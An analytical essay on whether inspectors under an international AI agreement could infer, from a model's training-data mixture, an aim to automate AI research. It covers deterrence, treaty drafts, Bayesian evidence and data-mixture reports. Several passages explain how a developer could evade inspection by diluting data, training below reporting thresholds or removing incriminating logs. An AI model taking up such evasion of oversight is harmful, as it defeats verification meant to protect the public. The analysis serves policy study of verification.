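# Training data composition as evidence of a model's intended capabilities

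## Training data, automated AI research and the idea of inspection

The composition of a model's training data is how much of each kind of material it contains, such as web text, computer code, scientific papers and records of software agents at work. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, gets most of its abilities from this material and from practice on tasks that the developer sets. The composition may therefore be evidence of what the developer wanted the model to do.

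Some proposals for international limits on AI would restrict building systems that can do AI research on their own, but not ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. Inspectors cannot tell the two apart by counting chips, because both are built with the same data centres, chips and software, but they might be able to by reading the training data.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the function returns a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program runs through trillions of tokens and keeps adjusting the weights $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

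$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really stood at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. $L$ falls when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. Nothing in the formula refers to a purpose. It is the same for a model of cooking recipes and a model of machine-learning papers, and the two come out different because the $x$'s differ. Anyone who hopes to find intent in a pretraining run has to look mainly at the data.

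Mid-training repeats the procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Fine-tuning applies much the same arithmetic to examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question with a good answer or an agentic trajectory (a step-by-step record of a model using tools to carry out a task, including the results it received). In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, the model makes many attempts, and the training program raises the probability of whatever scored well. Most of the text in this stage is generated during the run, so an inspector could examine only the tasks and the scoring code beforehand.

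| Stage | Typical material | Rough size for a large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, books, papers | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected code, mathematics, long documents, agent records | Tens of billions to a few trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Worked answers, dialogues, trajectories | Thousands to millions of examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a scorer | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of tasks, with many attempts at each |

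These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and developers divide the stages differently. For inspection, the imbalance in size between stages matters more than the exact figures. A fine-tuning set of two billion tokens is one five-thousandth the size of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus, but it can change the model's behavior more than any equal amount of web text.

### Automated AI research

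Automated AI research means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme by the research group Epoch AI to divide this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI also sorted its own researchers' use of coding agents this way. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August, use had grown in every phase, though high-level planning was still a minimal share.

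AI assistance of this kind is already routine, so a limit needs a threshold somewhere above it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set theirs at fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call "intelligence recursion". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They illustrate it with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, nominally the equivalent of a million researchers. Their argument doesn't depend on a millionfold gain, since a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

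They see two reasons for other states to be alarmed. The state running such a process might keep control of it and gain weapons and economic power that no rival could match, or it might lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. A rival government therefore has grounds to act without knowing which will happen.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is more reserved in its 2026 report on the subject. It finds empirical support for rapid movement towards full automation, but much weaker evidence on how much automation would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If data runs short, or if skill on checkable problems doesn't carry over to messier ones, full automation might merely sustain the present rate of progress.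 IFP still lists serious dangers: less time to prepare defences against engineered viruses or cyberattacks, models that improve faster than their makers' monitoring, and a widening gap between what a company runs internally and what it sells. It recommends that governments prepare now and slow specific research activities only if they cross thresholds set in advance, which also depends on someone being able to recognise those activities.

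### Deterrence and what rivals can see

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from espionage to covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and finally broader hostilities.

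Under such a scheme, a government could mistakenly disable a data centre that only runs chatbots and start a conflict needlessly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, which would separate destabilising projects from acceptable use. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only a verdict.

Jason Ross Arnold criticised the scheme on this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He noted that the MAIM paper doesn't list what states should watch, and that it relies on computing power, chips and data centres, which are poor proxies. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it had begun trying to build superintelligence, and sabotage what was actually a national cloud-computing programme. Or its spies might miss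 a powerful new model architecture that needed no unusual quantity of chips. Arnold's example of such a miss was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost far less than its American counterparts and surprised officials in Washington. He wanted states to also track algorithms, architectures and data-efficient learning. He added that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, that the work would be spread across many laboratories and sites, and that spying to monitor a rival can easily become spying to steal from it. Because missing a real breakthrough could be fatal, a frightened government might strike on weak evidence.

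Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that verification could eventually supplement espionage. They restated their red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering the next generation. They also said that most projections have this process taking months to years, in response to the worry that it might finish within days or weeks.

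The reply has some force as a defence of deterrence, since abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's laboratories more transparent. But it doesn't solve Arnold's practical problem. A fleet of AI systems already doing research is a late sign, and a warehouse of chips is an early sign with too many possible explanations. Training data appears earlier than the fleet, because the developer has to assemble it before the model can do the research, and it is at least potentially more specific than a count of chips. But satellite images can't show it, so using it as evidence requires either theft or the developer's consent.

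### A treaty that would open the data

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted terms for such consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general AI capabilities before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research.

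The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of existing models above $10^{23}$. Runs above $10^{22}$ need advance approval, and under Article IV the developer's government must first give inspectors all the training code and data. The inspectors would read the data under supervision, with their access logged and protections against copying, and the coalition's technical body could refuse the run if it saw too little. Article VIII restricts research itself, including research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, but not work on particular applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance with that restriction, Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, recording where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

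The draft requires the training data to be handed over but makes little use of it. Article IV specifies a check that the training code uses only approved techniques, but no test of what the data may include. Inspectors would not have to establish anyone's purpose either, because Article II presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. Such a presumption works when nearly every large run is illegal regardless of its aim, but it would not work in a milder agreement that let companies train large commercial models and banned only models for automated research. Inspectors would then have to judge what a run was for, and the contents of the data would matter a great deal.

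They might matter under the strict draft too, in runs small enough to escape notice. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight per token. For a model with 70 billion weights, $10^{22}$ FLOP then pays for

$$\frac{10^{22}}{6 \times 7\times 10^{10}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{10}$$

tokens, or about 24 billion. That is ample for most fine-tuning. A developer who already held a capable model could fine-tune it on records of AI research below the reporting line, and Article IV would give inspectors no sight of the data. (Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model must also generate its attempts, and the research restrictions might catch either kind of work by another route.) The higher limit of $10^{23}$ leaves room for about 240 billion tokens, enough for a substantial mid-training stage, though here the inspectors would see the material first.

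Scher and colleagues were less worried about models already in use. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work, though this judgement quickly became outdated.

### What the laboratories say they want

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was making strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it had already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The company's chief scientist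 was also calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Fortune).

According to OpenAI's follow-up that November, also titled *Research acceleration*, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

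Other companies have been nearly as open. IFP counts several with the explicit goal of automating AI research and development, and cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that date full automation to 2028 or earlier. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It also quotes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models were likely improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster.

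When a company has published its aim with a date attached, an inspector does not need to infer that aim from the ratio of code to web text. Data inspection is useful mainly where a developer denies the aim or does not disclose it, as might a secret state programme or a company that has promised to stop. Companies' current openness is also a poor guide to how they would behave under a treaty, since they announced their aims when no binding limit gave them a reason to hide them.

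A developer's open declarations can still leave unclear whether humans will direct its automated researcher. In its November update, OpenAI asked readers not to take its reporting as "an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI). An automated researcher under human direction could have exactly the same training data as one that runs the whole development loop by itself. They differ in who makes the decisions after training.

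### The argument from data to aim

Suppose a developer denies building an automated AI researcher and hands over its training data to prove it. An inspector who judges the claim from that data relies on four premises.

1. **Data for AI research is distinctive.** A developer who wants a model to automate AI research uses material that the maker of an ordinary product would not use, or would not use in such quantity.
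2. **Other data could not replace it.** General code, mathematics and science would not produce the same ability without the distinctive material.
3. **Inspectors can measure it.** Given access to trillions of tokens, they can find the relevant material and estimate how much there is.
4. **The data shown is the data used.** The developer has not withheld, swapped or added anything, a condition that researchers hope to check with protocols known as proof of training data.

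Accusing a developer on the basis of its training data requires less than clearing it. To support an accusation, the inspector must find distinctive material that an ordinary product would not need, and measure it. There is little reason to suspect that the material was planted, because few developers would put incriminating data in their own files. An inspector who wants to clear the developer has to argue from the absence of such material. That absence counts in the developer's favour only if the model could not have learned the same skills from other data, the search would have found the material if it were there, and the files are complete.

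Programming could make either verdict wrong. According to IFP, models that forecast the automation of AI research typically divide the necessary skill into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Every company that sells a coding assistant has a commercial reason to train for software engineering.

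## When a data mixture is evidence of what a model is for

Coding companies and automated-research projects both train heavily on software, so an inspector has to ask how much of each material the run contains and how surprising that amount would be if the developer were making an ordinary product. There are several correct ways to measure the amount, and they can give different answers.

### Ways of counting

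Suppose an inspector has sorted every document $d$ in a training run into categories. The share of category $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{d \in k} w_d}{\sum_{d} w_d},$$

where the lower sum covers the whole run and $w_d$ is the weight given to each document. Setting $w_d = 1$ counts documents. Setting it to the document's length $n_d$ counts tokens, and setting it to $n_d r_d$, where $r_d$ is the number of times the training program goes through the document, counts what the model saw.

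A data type's share of a mixture can vary widely depending on whether it is measured in documents, tokens in the corpus or tokens processed during training. A hypothetical corpus contains a million web pages of 1,000 tokens each and 10,000 agentic trajectories of 50,000 tokens each. If the model is trained on the pages once and the trajectories four times, the trajectories make up 1% of the documents, 33% of the tokens in the corpus and 67% of the tokens processed. The 67% figure is the most closely related to what the model learned, though a fourth pass over the same data usually adds less than the first. The 33% figure is a better guide to the developer's effort, because someone had to obtain or generate every token in the corpus.

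The mixture in the configuration file can also differ from the mixture the model is trained on. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) documents a clear case in VectraYX-600M, a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model that Santillana trained as an independent researcher. His program drew about 10 billion tokens of text from several bins according to fixed weights.

| Material | Configured share | Realised share |
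| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish web and encyclopedia text | 45% | about 34% |
| Code and technical text | 23% | about 65% |
| Security text | 22% | about 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning examples | 10% | about 0.1% |

The small bins ran out early, and the program then filled the run from the large ones. The configuration gave fine-tuning examples ten per cent of the run, or a billion tokens, but the model saw only about ten million. The program would have had to repeat those examples about a hundred times to reach the configured share. An inspector with only the configuration file would have overstated the fine-tuning data a hundredfold and understated the code by a factor of nearly three, even though no one had lied. Such errors are largest for small specialised datasets, and data made for AI research is likely to be in that category.

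A dataset's share of the training mixture also depends on which stage is measured. Santillana also trained a larger version, VectraYX-1B, on about 65 billion tokens of text in three phases. The last phase had about 6 billion tokens, and 30% of its mixture was examples of tool use. If the run kept to that proportion, tool-use data made up just under 3% of all the text training. A developer could honestly declare either percentage. A rule that limits a share therefore needs to specify the unit, how repeats are counted and which stage it covers, and to require the proportions actually used in training.

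### Aim, ability and market

A data mixture might be evidence of what the developer intends, what the model will be able to do, or what the developer expects to sell. These are easy to confuse, and the first two can differ widely, as they do for VectraYX-600M. Its configured weights are the better evidence of intention. They assign nearly a third of the mixture to security text and fine-tuning examples, so Santillana evidently wanted a security assistant. The realised mixture, which formed the model's abilities, looks more like that of a code model that can also process Spanish.

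The models' ability to call tools also did not track the amount of tool-use data in their training. Santillana gave both models prompts from their own tool-use training examples and checked whether they produced a correctly formed tool call, the structured text a model uses to ask other software to run a command. The 600M model succeeded in all six cases, although such examples made up at most a thousandth of its training data. The 1B model failed every time in repeated tests of four to six examples, despite its dedicated tool-use phase. Santillana thinks the smaller model had already learned bracketed, structured text from the large amount of code in its training data, so a few examples were enough. A better-designed round of fine-tuning, which took about 3.3 hours on one graphics processor, later raised the 1B model's success rate on all 269 examples from 10% to 96%.

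This is a preprint about two very small models, and the skill in question is producing a format. Santillana calls the comparison a natural experiment because the models also differ in size and length of training. It would be rash to infer much about research ability from the result, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that a category's share of the training data measures the corresponding skill.

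The problem remains at large scale. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for monitoring large training runs through their chips, with rules that could cover properties of the training data. But he noted that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's practical capabilities from the properties of its training, so it was unclear where to set any threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a wider study of verification, likewise holds that although inspectors may confirm that a developer followed a technical rule, someone must still show separately that the rule addresses the danger.

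Three hypothetical developers illustrate the difficulty. A software company trains a coding assistant on public code, bug reports and agentic trajectories, many of them about machine learning because many of its customers write machine-learning software. A university trains a small tutor on textbooks, papers and marked assignments from its machine-learning course. A secret government project trains a research agent on much the same material as the software company, plus a few billion tokens of experiment logs from its own laboratory.

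The tutor ranks as the most suspicious of the three by share of machine-learning material, since it may have been trained on little else, but a small model that can explain gradient descent to undergraduates is far from able to run a laboratory. The software company's assistant might be able to do much of an AI researcher's job, even though nobody at the company intended to build a researcher. The secret project might try to build one and fail. If the company later used its finished assistant to help develop its next model, the assistant's purpose would have changed with no change to its training data.

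A company that expects to sell coding products has an innocent explanation for its training data. A secret project can give the same explanation by calling itself a coding business. An inspector would have to check that claim against customers, prices and sales staff, none of which appear in a training corpus.

If a rule targets what a model can do, testing the finished model is more direct than examining its training data. Shavit suggested combining the two, for example in a rule that allows more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code generation only if the model scores below a limit on chosen benchmarks. But the data is available sooner, and it can provide probabilistic evidence of what the developer planned, which a test score cannot.

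### How far a feature should move an inspector

Call the aim of automating AI research $A$ and some feature of the data $F$. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(\text{not } A \mid F)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often developers with the aim would have the feature divided by how often developers without the aim would. A feature is a signature of the aim if this ratio is well above one. The feature's share of the corpus affects the ratio only through those two probabilities.

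Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector sees a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a developer is aiming for a particular capability. She then finds a large quantity of machine-learning code in the training data. If 90% of developers with that aim and 60% of developers without that aim would have such code, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the odds become 4.5 to 7, and her estimate rises only to 39%. If she instead finds logs of language-model training experiments rewritten as agentic trajectories, which 50% of developers with the aim and 5% of the others would have, the ratio is 10 and her estimate rises to 81%.

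If she searches for the logs and there are none, she has to use the probabilities of *not* having them, which are 0.5 and 0.95. The ratio is then about 0.53, and her estimate falls to 18%.

| Feature (invented numbers) | Probability with the aim | Probability without it | Estimate if present | Estimate if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much machine-learning code | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% | 10% |
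| Experiment logs as trajectories | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81% | 18% |

The logs are strong evidence when present because ordinary developers rarely have them. Their absence is much weaker evidence, since half of the developers with the aim would not use them. Finding machine-learning code means little, but a corpus with hardly any would lower the estimate to 10%, because almost nobody could pursue the aim without it. A feature would be strong evidence both when present and when absent only if nearly all developers with the aim had it and almost no others did.

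The imbalance also follows from arithmetic. Before looking, the inspector should give herself an 18.5% chance of finding the logs ($0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05$). Her possible estimates after looking, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the 30% she began with. Since she is less likely to find the logs than not, finding them must raise her estimate more than not finding them lowers it.

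How strongly a likelihood ratio of 10 implicates a developer depends on how likely the forbidden aim was before anyone saw the logs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs have that aim, and the logs turn up in 10 of those 20 and in 49 of the other 980. An inspectorate would flag 59 developers, of whom only 10, or 17%, would be guilty. That is enough to decide whom to question next, but far too little to justify a public accusation, let alone the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss.

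The invented 5% is also an average across every kind of ordinary developer. A company that sells coding agents to AI laboratories might have a 30% chance of holding such logs for innocent reasons. The ratio would then be only 1.7, and finding the logs would raise a 30% suspicion only to 42%. The inspector must therefore always say which innocent explanation she is testing against, because a feature that distinguishes a research agent from a chatbot may not distinguish it from a coding product.

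Many weak features may not add up to strong evidence, because they can share a cause. If five features were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be 7.6, which would raise the estimate from 30% to 76%. But machine-learning code, documentation for training libraries and records of agents debugging scripts tend to appear together in the data for any serious coding product. If one decision to build such a product explains all five features, the inspector learns little more from finding all five than from finding one, and the estimate should stay close to the 39% that a single feature would give.

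Developers may also conceal data, so a clean corpus is useful evidence only to the extent that the developer could not have cleaned it. Shavit models the developer as a "covert adversary", one who will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Suppose that four in five of the developers who have both the aim and the logs remove the logs before inspection. The probability that the inspector sees the logs, given the aim, then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Finding them would now raise her estimate only to 46%, and not finding them would barely lower it, to 29%.

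Nobody has measured these probabilities. Published recipes for ordinary models can give a rough idea of how common a feature is among developers who don't have the aim. There is no comparable sample of developers who have the aim and hide it, so the other probability in the ratio has to come from judgement about what such a project would need.

### The biological-data threshold

Governments have nonetheless written rules that classify models by the contents of their training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, including how they protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold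 was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones, and the order did not ban models that exceeded them.

Biological sequences are easy to recognise because they are long strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins, and most come from a handful of well-known public databases. The models were also distinct in their training data and their developers. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred of them and found that most had trained only on biological sequences, so "primarily" was easy to judge in the typical case. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, whereas well-funded companies dominate frontier language models.

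In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead counted only three public models above the rule's computing limit. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion weights, clearly qualified. It was trained on a trillion protein tokens, using about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Galactica, one of the three, was a language model trained mostly on text, with some biological databases mixed in. Epoch AI thought the rule probably didn't cover Galactica because biology was a minority of its data, so its status depended on the meaning of "primarily".

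The order also didn't specify which stages of training to count. Epoch AI mentions a protein model made by fine-tuning Llama-7B, a general language model, on a set of instructions about molecules and proteins. Biology was a small part of the model's whole training history, but the model could be classified differently if only the fine-tuning stage counted.

A developer could also dilute the mixture. Adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text to xTrimoPGLM's training data would have reduced proteins to less than half of the data and raised the training compute to about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still far under the general limit. The model would still have been trained on every protein sequence. Epoch AI pointed out that this could happen without any intent to avoid reporting. A general model trained with $10^{25}$ operations on about ten trillion tokens could include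 all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences in its training data, and its developer would not have to report it to the government.

"Biological sequence data" is also a very broad category for a rule about weapons. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, about 2% of the entries are viral, and only some of those come from known pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) instead proposes sorting types of biological data into five levels, based on the dangerous abilities each type could be expected to give a model. The vast majority of biological data would be at level zero, with no restrictions, while the top level would include measurements of virus variants that spread more easily than natural strains.

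Some experiments support tying ability to the type of training data in this way. Bloomfield and colleagues cite results from two models. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Some of the same researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity. An inspector who checked only the original training data would have cleared the model before this fine-tuning.

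The proposal explicitly assumes that data produces abilities closely related to its content. It notes that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. It also says the levels would need revision if models generalise well from limited kinds of data. This objection applies more strongly to AI research than to virology, because ordinary programming overlaps heavily with the work of an AI laboratory, while little outside virology could teach a model about viral genomes.

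The threshold is a precedent for drafting a rule about data composition, but not for enforcing one. The government has since rescinded the order that set it (Peppin et al., 2025), which left little time to see whether it worked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Congress has enacted no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, and a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biology does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country or other entity of concern.

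### The chemical weapons test

The Chemical Weapons Convention has covered dual-use material for much longer and uses a different test. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, all toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

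A state that claims to be making pesticide must have the chemicals that pesticide makers use, in amounts they could use. Inspectors ask how likely the state's holdings would be if its declaration were true, so they don't have to prove intent. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, with the declared purpose as the innocent explanation. The test sets no fixed threshold for any chemical's share of the total, so a state can't pass by diluting a suspicious chemical with harmless ones. Fertiliser stored next to a warehouse of nerve agent doesn't make the nerve agent more consistent with farming.

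This is practicable for three reasons. First, chemicals have fixed identities, and the treaty lists those that call for verification. Second, industry's needs are known well enough to put numbers on. Article II counts equipment as a weapons production facility if it makes a weapons-capable chemical that has no permitted use above one tonne a year, but it exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne. It also exempts an unavoidable by-product of up to 3% of a plant's output if the plant is open to inspection. Third, states must provide a baseline to check against. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains that they must declare their weapons and production facilities within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them.

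Regulators can easily require developers to declare their training data, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already make developers hand it over before larger runs. It is harder to assign each piece of data to a single category. A script that trains an image classifier is an example of both software engineering and machine-learning engineering, and it might also help a model learn to do AI research, so two competent inspectors could classify it differently and both be right.

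The analogy with chemicals is even weaker for quantity. OPCW inspectors work with a definition of "consumption" as the conversion of one chemical into another, so in principle they can compare what went into a plant with what came out and ask about the difference. Training does not use up data, so the same files can train both a commercial assistant and a secret research agent, and no shortfall would reveal the second run.

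A small share of a training corpus can also matter. The draft treaty's 3% allowance for by-products would let a corpus of ten trillion tokens include 300 billion tokens of AI research material. That is more than twelve times what a developer could use to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model while staying below the treaty's reporting threshold. An absolute limit in tokens would prevent this, but a coding company might exceed it just because its copy of public software contains many machine-learning projects.

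An AI agreement could borrow the order of the questions. The developer would first declare a product, and inspectors would then ask whether the types and quantities of data fit it. This would work well when the declaration is narrow. If the university declared only a tutor, it would have to explain a billion tokens of agents running pretraining experiments, because a tutor doesn't need them. A declared "general-purpose assistant" is much harder to contradict, because almost any text is consistent with it. To find an inconsistency, inspectors would need to know how much machine-learning material the training data for such assistants normally contains.

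## What general-purpose models are trained on

Several developers publish what they trained their models on, some down to the individual dataset. Inspectors can compare these figures with the training data of a model declared to be a "general-purpose assistant". The figures give a fair idea of how much code and mathematics is normal, but they are much less useful for judging how much machine learning material is normal, because developers mostly sort data by source rather than subject.

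### Published mixtures

A data mixture is formally a list of weights. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as $k = (k_1, \dots, k_n)$, where $k_i$ is the probability that the training program draws its next text from domain $i$, and the weights add up to one. A domain is often just a source, such as one web crawl or one code archive. Ideally the developer would use

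$$k^* = \arg\min_{k} L_{\text{val}}(\theta(k)),$$

which is the mixture that gives the trained model $\theta(k)$ the lowest error $L_{\text{val}}$ on a set of evaluation texts. Nobody can afford to train a full-size model on every candidate, so developers fall back on simple rules or on trials with small models. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open 7-billion-weight model from two institutes in Beijing, describes a search of this kind. Its developers compared mixtures on a model with 0.3 billion weights, using its training loss and its results on knowledge, code and mathematics as a guide.

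The developer's aim affects the formula only through the validation loss, $L_{\text{val}}$. Two developers who both test for programming will tend to arrive at similar data mixtures, even if one wants to sell a coding assistant and the other wants to automate its own laboratory.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an older data mix that shows how much the proportions have changed. The main training stage of this 65-billion-weight model took 47% of its data from RefinedWeb, a filtered crawl of the web, and used 1% mathematics. The developers limited code to about 10% by leaving out half of their code samples. A later training stage on long documents used 30% code and 40% mathematics.

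More recent models start with more code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a first phase of 23 trillion tokens, of which 14.6% were code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 23% code in the first phase and 42% in the second, for a model whose developers designed its vocabulary with programming in mind. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open model intended to work through a computer's command line. Its developers raised the share of code from 40% to 70% during the second stage of pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-training stage at NVIDIA in which about 65% of the tokens were software-engineering material.

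| Model and stage | Web text | Code | Mathematics | Agent records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM360 K2, main stage | at least 47% | about 10% | 1% | – |
| LLM360 K2, long-document stage | – | 30% | 40% | – |
| German–English model, first phase | at least 50% | 15% | 6% | – |
| Mellum2, first phase | about 70% | 23% | 6% | – |
| Mellum2, second phase | – | 42% | – | – |
| IQuest-Q1, second pretraining stage | – | 40% rising to 70% | – | – |
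| ZGCM-1, mid-training | – | about 20% | about 20% | 1.5% rising to 3.3% |
| NVIDIA recipe, mid-training | – | 65% | – | 10% |

A dash marks a missing figure and does not mean zero.

The mix of training data can differ as much between stages of training as between models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* calls the usual order "web early, curated late" and traces it to Llama 3.1 and other earlier models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same shift, from general text towards science, mathematics and code, over 12.5 trillion tokens. An inspector who saw only the data from the last stage of a general-purpose model's training could easily mistake the model for a specialised one.

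The labels and units are also less precise than they appear. In the German–English model, about 30% of the first phase was synthetic web text, written or rewritten by a model, but the table still lists it as web. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A legal limit in tokens would have to name the tokenizer, or a developer could fit a fifth more text under the limit by splitting it into longer pieces.

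The table has no column for scientific papers because developers categorize them differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts them under long documents, where the developers gave priority to papers and technical reports. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, includes them in both its mathematics and science data and its long-document data. *ZGCM-1* lists scanned academic documents and papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics and computing, as separate sources. A model needs long texts in its training data to learn to handle long inputs, and papers are long and carefully written, so a developer could include many of them for that reason alone.

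### Where disclosure stops

The most complete descriptions of training data come from smaller or deliberately open projects. *GLM-5* reports 27 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.55 trillion of mid-training, but does not give the shares of code, mathematics or papers. It gives few other quantities, but does report that the developers built about 160 billion unique tokens from some 10 million pairs of bug reports and the code changes made in response. If the model saw each pair once, these tokens made up about a tenth of mid-training and 0.6% of all the text before fine-tuning.

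*DeepSeek-V4* names the main components of a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, lists "refined training and data recipes" among the reasons the model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. If a recipe can contribute to such a gain, a company has a good commercial reason to keep it private. Singhal and colleagues complain that technical reports describe mid-training only at a high level and rarely explain how developers build, filter and weight the data.

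Even a full release can leave the training mixture unclear. *K2-Horizon* (2026) accompanies public datasets and lists their sizes on disk: 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text, 4.5 of mathematics, 3.3 of code reasoning, and 8.4 of a category called "behaviors", which includes planning and games. Size on disk doesn't show how often training drew on each dataset. An inspector would have to work that out from the training configuration and logs. The project also publishes its logs.

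None of the shares in the table comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the baseline describes only other developers' models. Inspectors who wanted to know what is normal at the companies that have plans with target dates for automating AI research would have to get the figures from those companies.

### Why a coding assistant needs records of agents

Some fairly modest models are now trained on agentic trajectories. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on a user's own device, and the second of its two mid-training phases adds tool use and agentic trajectories. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model with an updated Korean web corpus and reports a substantial increase in the proportion of agentic and software-engineering data.

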